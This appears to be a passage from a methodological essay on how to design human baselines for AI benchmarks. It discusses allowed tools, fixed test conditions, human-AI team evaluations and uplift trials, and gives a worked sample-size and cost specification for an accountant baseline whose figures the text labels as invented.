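"Usual tools" increasingly include AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the 424 online workers who supplied the human baseline could use AI to look things up, as long as they didn't rely on it entirely. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), the 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers could use calculators and electronic dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots. A model that beats the first study's baseline has therefore beaten people who were allowed some AI help.

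### The objection that fixed conditions are unrealistic

Standardizing a baseline can remove what helps people do their jobs well. Barton concedes that the accountants had no coworkers to ask and lacked the knowledge of a company that comes from years of working there. The tasks had also evolved to catch out AI models, so one overlooked number could ruin a whole answer. One task writer thought that the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Carvalho and colleagues made a similar complaint about Microsoft's physician baseline.

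Researchers can standardize more than one set of test conditions. Kang and colleagues recommend one of their four conditions, with the question first and unlimited viewing, as the standard baseline, and use the others to diagnose why people and models make mistakes. Microsoft's later study also reported scores both with and without references, which gave readers more information than another argument about fairness would have.

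Each extra baseline costs money, and a company with four baselines can advertise the one that makes its product look best. Researchers can prevent this by naming the main baseline before they collect any data. Adding baselines also doesn't help if they all omit the same part of the job. Barton mentions talking to clients and asking the right questions, and the accounting study would have omitted both even with more time or better software.

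### Measuring people who work with AI

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) objects to evaluations that pit AI against people. It argues that developers build what benchmarks reward, so tests in which AI must beat people push them towards systems that replace people. Such tests give developers little reason to build a system that asks a useful question, admits uncertainty or helps its user learn. The paper therefore proposes focusing mainly on how well people perform when working with AI. According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson had argued in 2025 for similar tests, which they called "centaur evaluations".

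Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screening. A second stage would use AI models that imitate human users, and only systems close to release would need a full test with real people. They admit that simulated users can't replace real ones, because they probably show less fatigue, bias and variety.

Their proposed first experiment would use real problems from open-source software. Developers would work alone, alongside an AI at the same time, or in turns with it, and the AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether developers were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and how well they later handled new problems without it. The last measure is useful because a team could score highly even if its human member learned nothing.

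The evidence on human–AI teams is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence better than either did alone. But in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped its accountants, but dropped the plan because the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement. Testing teams seems most informative when people can still contribute something the AI lacks.

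Human uplift studies, experiments that measure how access to AI changes people's performance, also require a human baseline. To know whether AI helped, researchers need to compare participants with similar people who worked without it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who run these studies. The specialists said that participants varied widely in their skill at using AI, that systems changed during a study, and that it was hard to keep AI away from the comparison group because so much everyday software includes it.

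The 16 studies had a median of 110 participants, mostly people who were easy to reach. If researchers split 110 people into two equal groups, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. A study of that size is enough to detect a large benefit but could easily miss a modest one.

### A specification for one task

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system could replace an accountant on month-end closes, and whether it would help one. The pay figures and the spread of scores below are invented, but researchers could get real ones from a small pilot.

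| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | Licensed accountants with three to eight years' experience who have done a close in the past year |
| Recruitment | Random invitations from a professional register, with the acceptance rate reported |
| Tasks | 32 closes, of which each person receives four at random |
| Time | Two hours of practice, then up to three hours per close |
| Pay | $75 an hour, plus $100 for each close that scores at least 80% |
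| Main baseline | Usual software, web search without AI summaries, and a colleague who answers questions |
| Second baseline | Usual software only |
| Third baseline | The main conditions plus a named version of the AI system |
| AI alone | The same files, instructions, software, search and colleague as the main baseline |
| Sample | 64 people per baseline, 192 in all, assigned at random |
| Results to report | Average, median and best scores, with uncertainty, time spent and the number who dropped out |

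The "colleague" is a staff member who answers from a prepared file on the company. This gives participants a little of what Mercor's accountants lacked, and lets researchers see whether people or the AI ask better questions. The second baseline shows how much search and the colleague contribute, and the third shows whether the AI helps. The pilot should also include the AI, because the researchers will need harder closes if it already scores 100%.

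**Sample size.** Suppose the accountants' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With *n* people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 20/√*n*, which is about 5 points for 64 people and 11 points for 12 people, the size of Mercor's group. With 64 people in each of two baseline groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between them.

More accountants can't make up for too few closes. If the gap between the AI and people varies from one close to another with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for closes in general is

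1.96 × √(20²/64 + 15²/32) ≈ 7 points.

This ignores variation between the AI's own runs, which the researchers can reduce cheaply by repeating them.

**Cost.** Each accountant works for up to 14 hours and can earn $1,050 plus $400 in bonuses, so 192 accountants cost at most $278,400. If one staff member can play the colleague for eight people at once, that adds $14,400. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took an average of 30 hours to design and build. At the accountants' base rate of $75 an hour, 32 closes would cost $72,000 to write. The total is about $365,000, excluding the researchers' salaries and the cost of the AI. The main baseline alone would cost $172,000.

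If TasteVal had 24 human attempts at the reported average cost, they cost about $219,000 in total. The 424 online workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* spent about 53 minutes each at £15 an hour, or roughly £5,700 altogether. Online workers are far cheaper, but they can't provide a baseline for how well accountants perform.

The researchers should say in advance what would count as a tie. Suppose they decide that a gap of less than 10 points doesn't matter, and call the AI and the accountants equal only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within 10 points of zero. With a margin of error of 7 points, the measured gap would have to be under 3 points, and an AI that was truly equal would pass only about 57% of the time. Doubling the number of accountants and the number of closes in the main baseline would raise that chance to almost 95% and the cost to $344,000.
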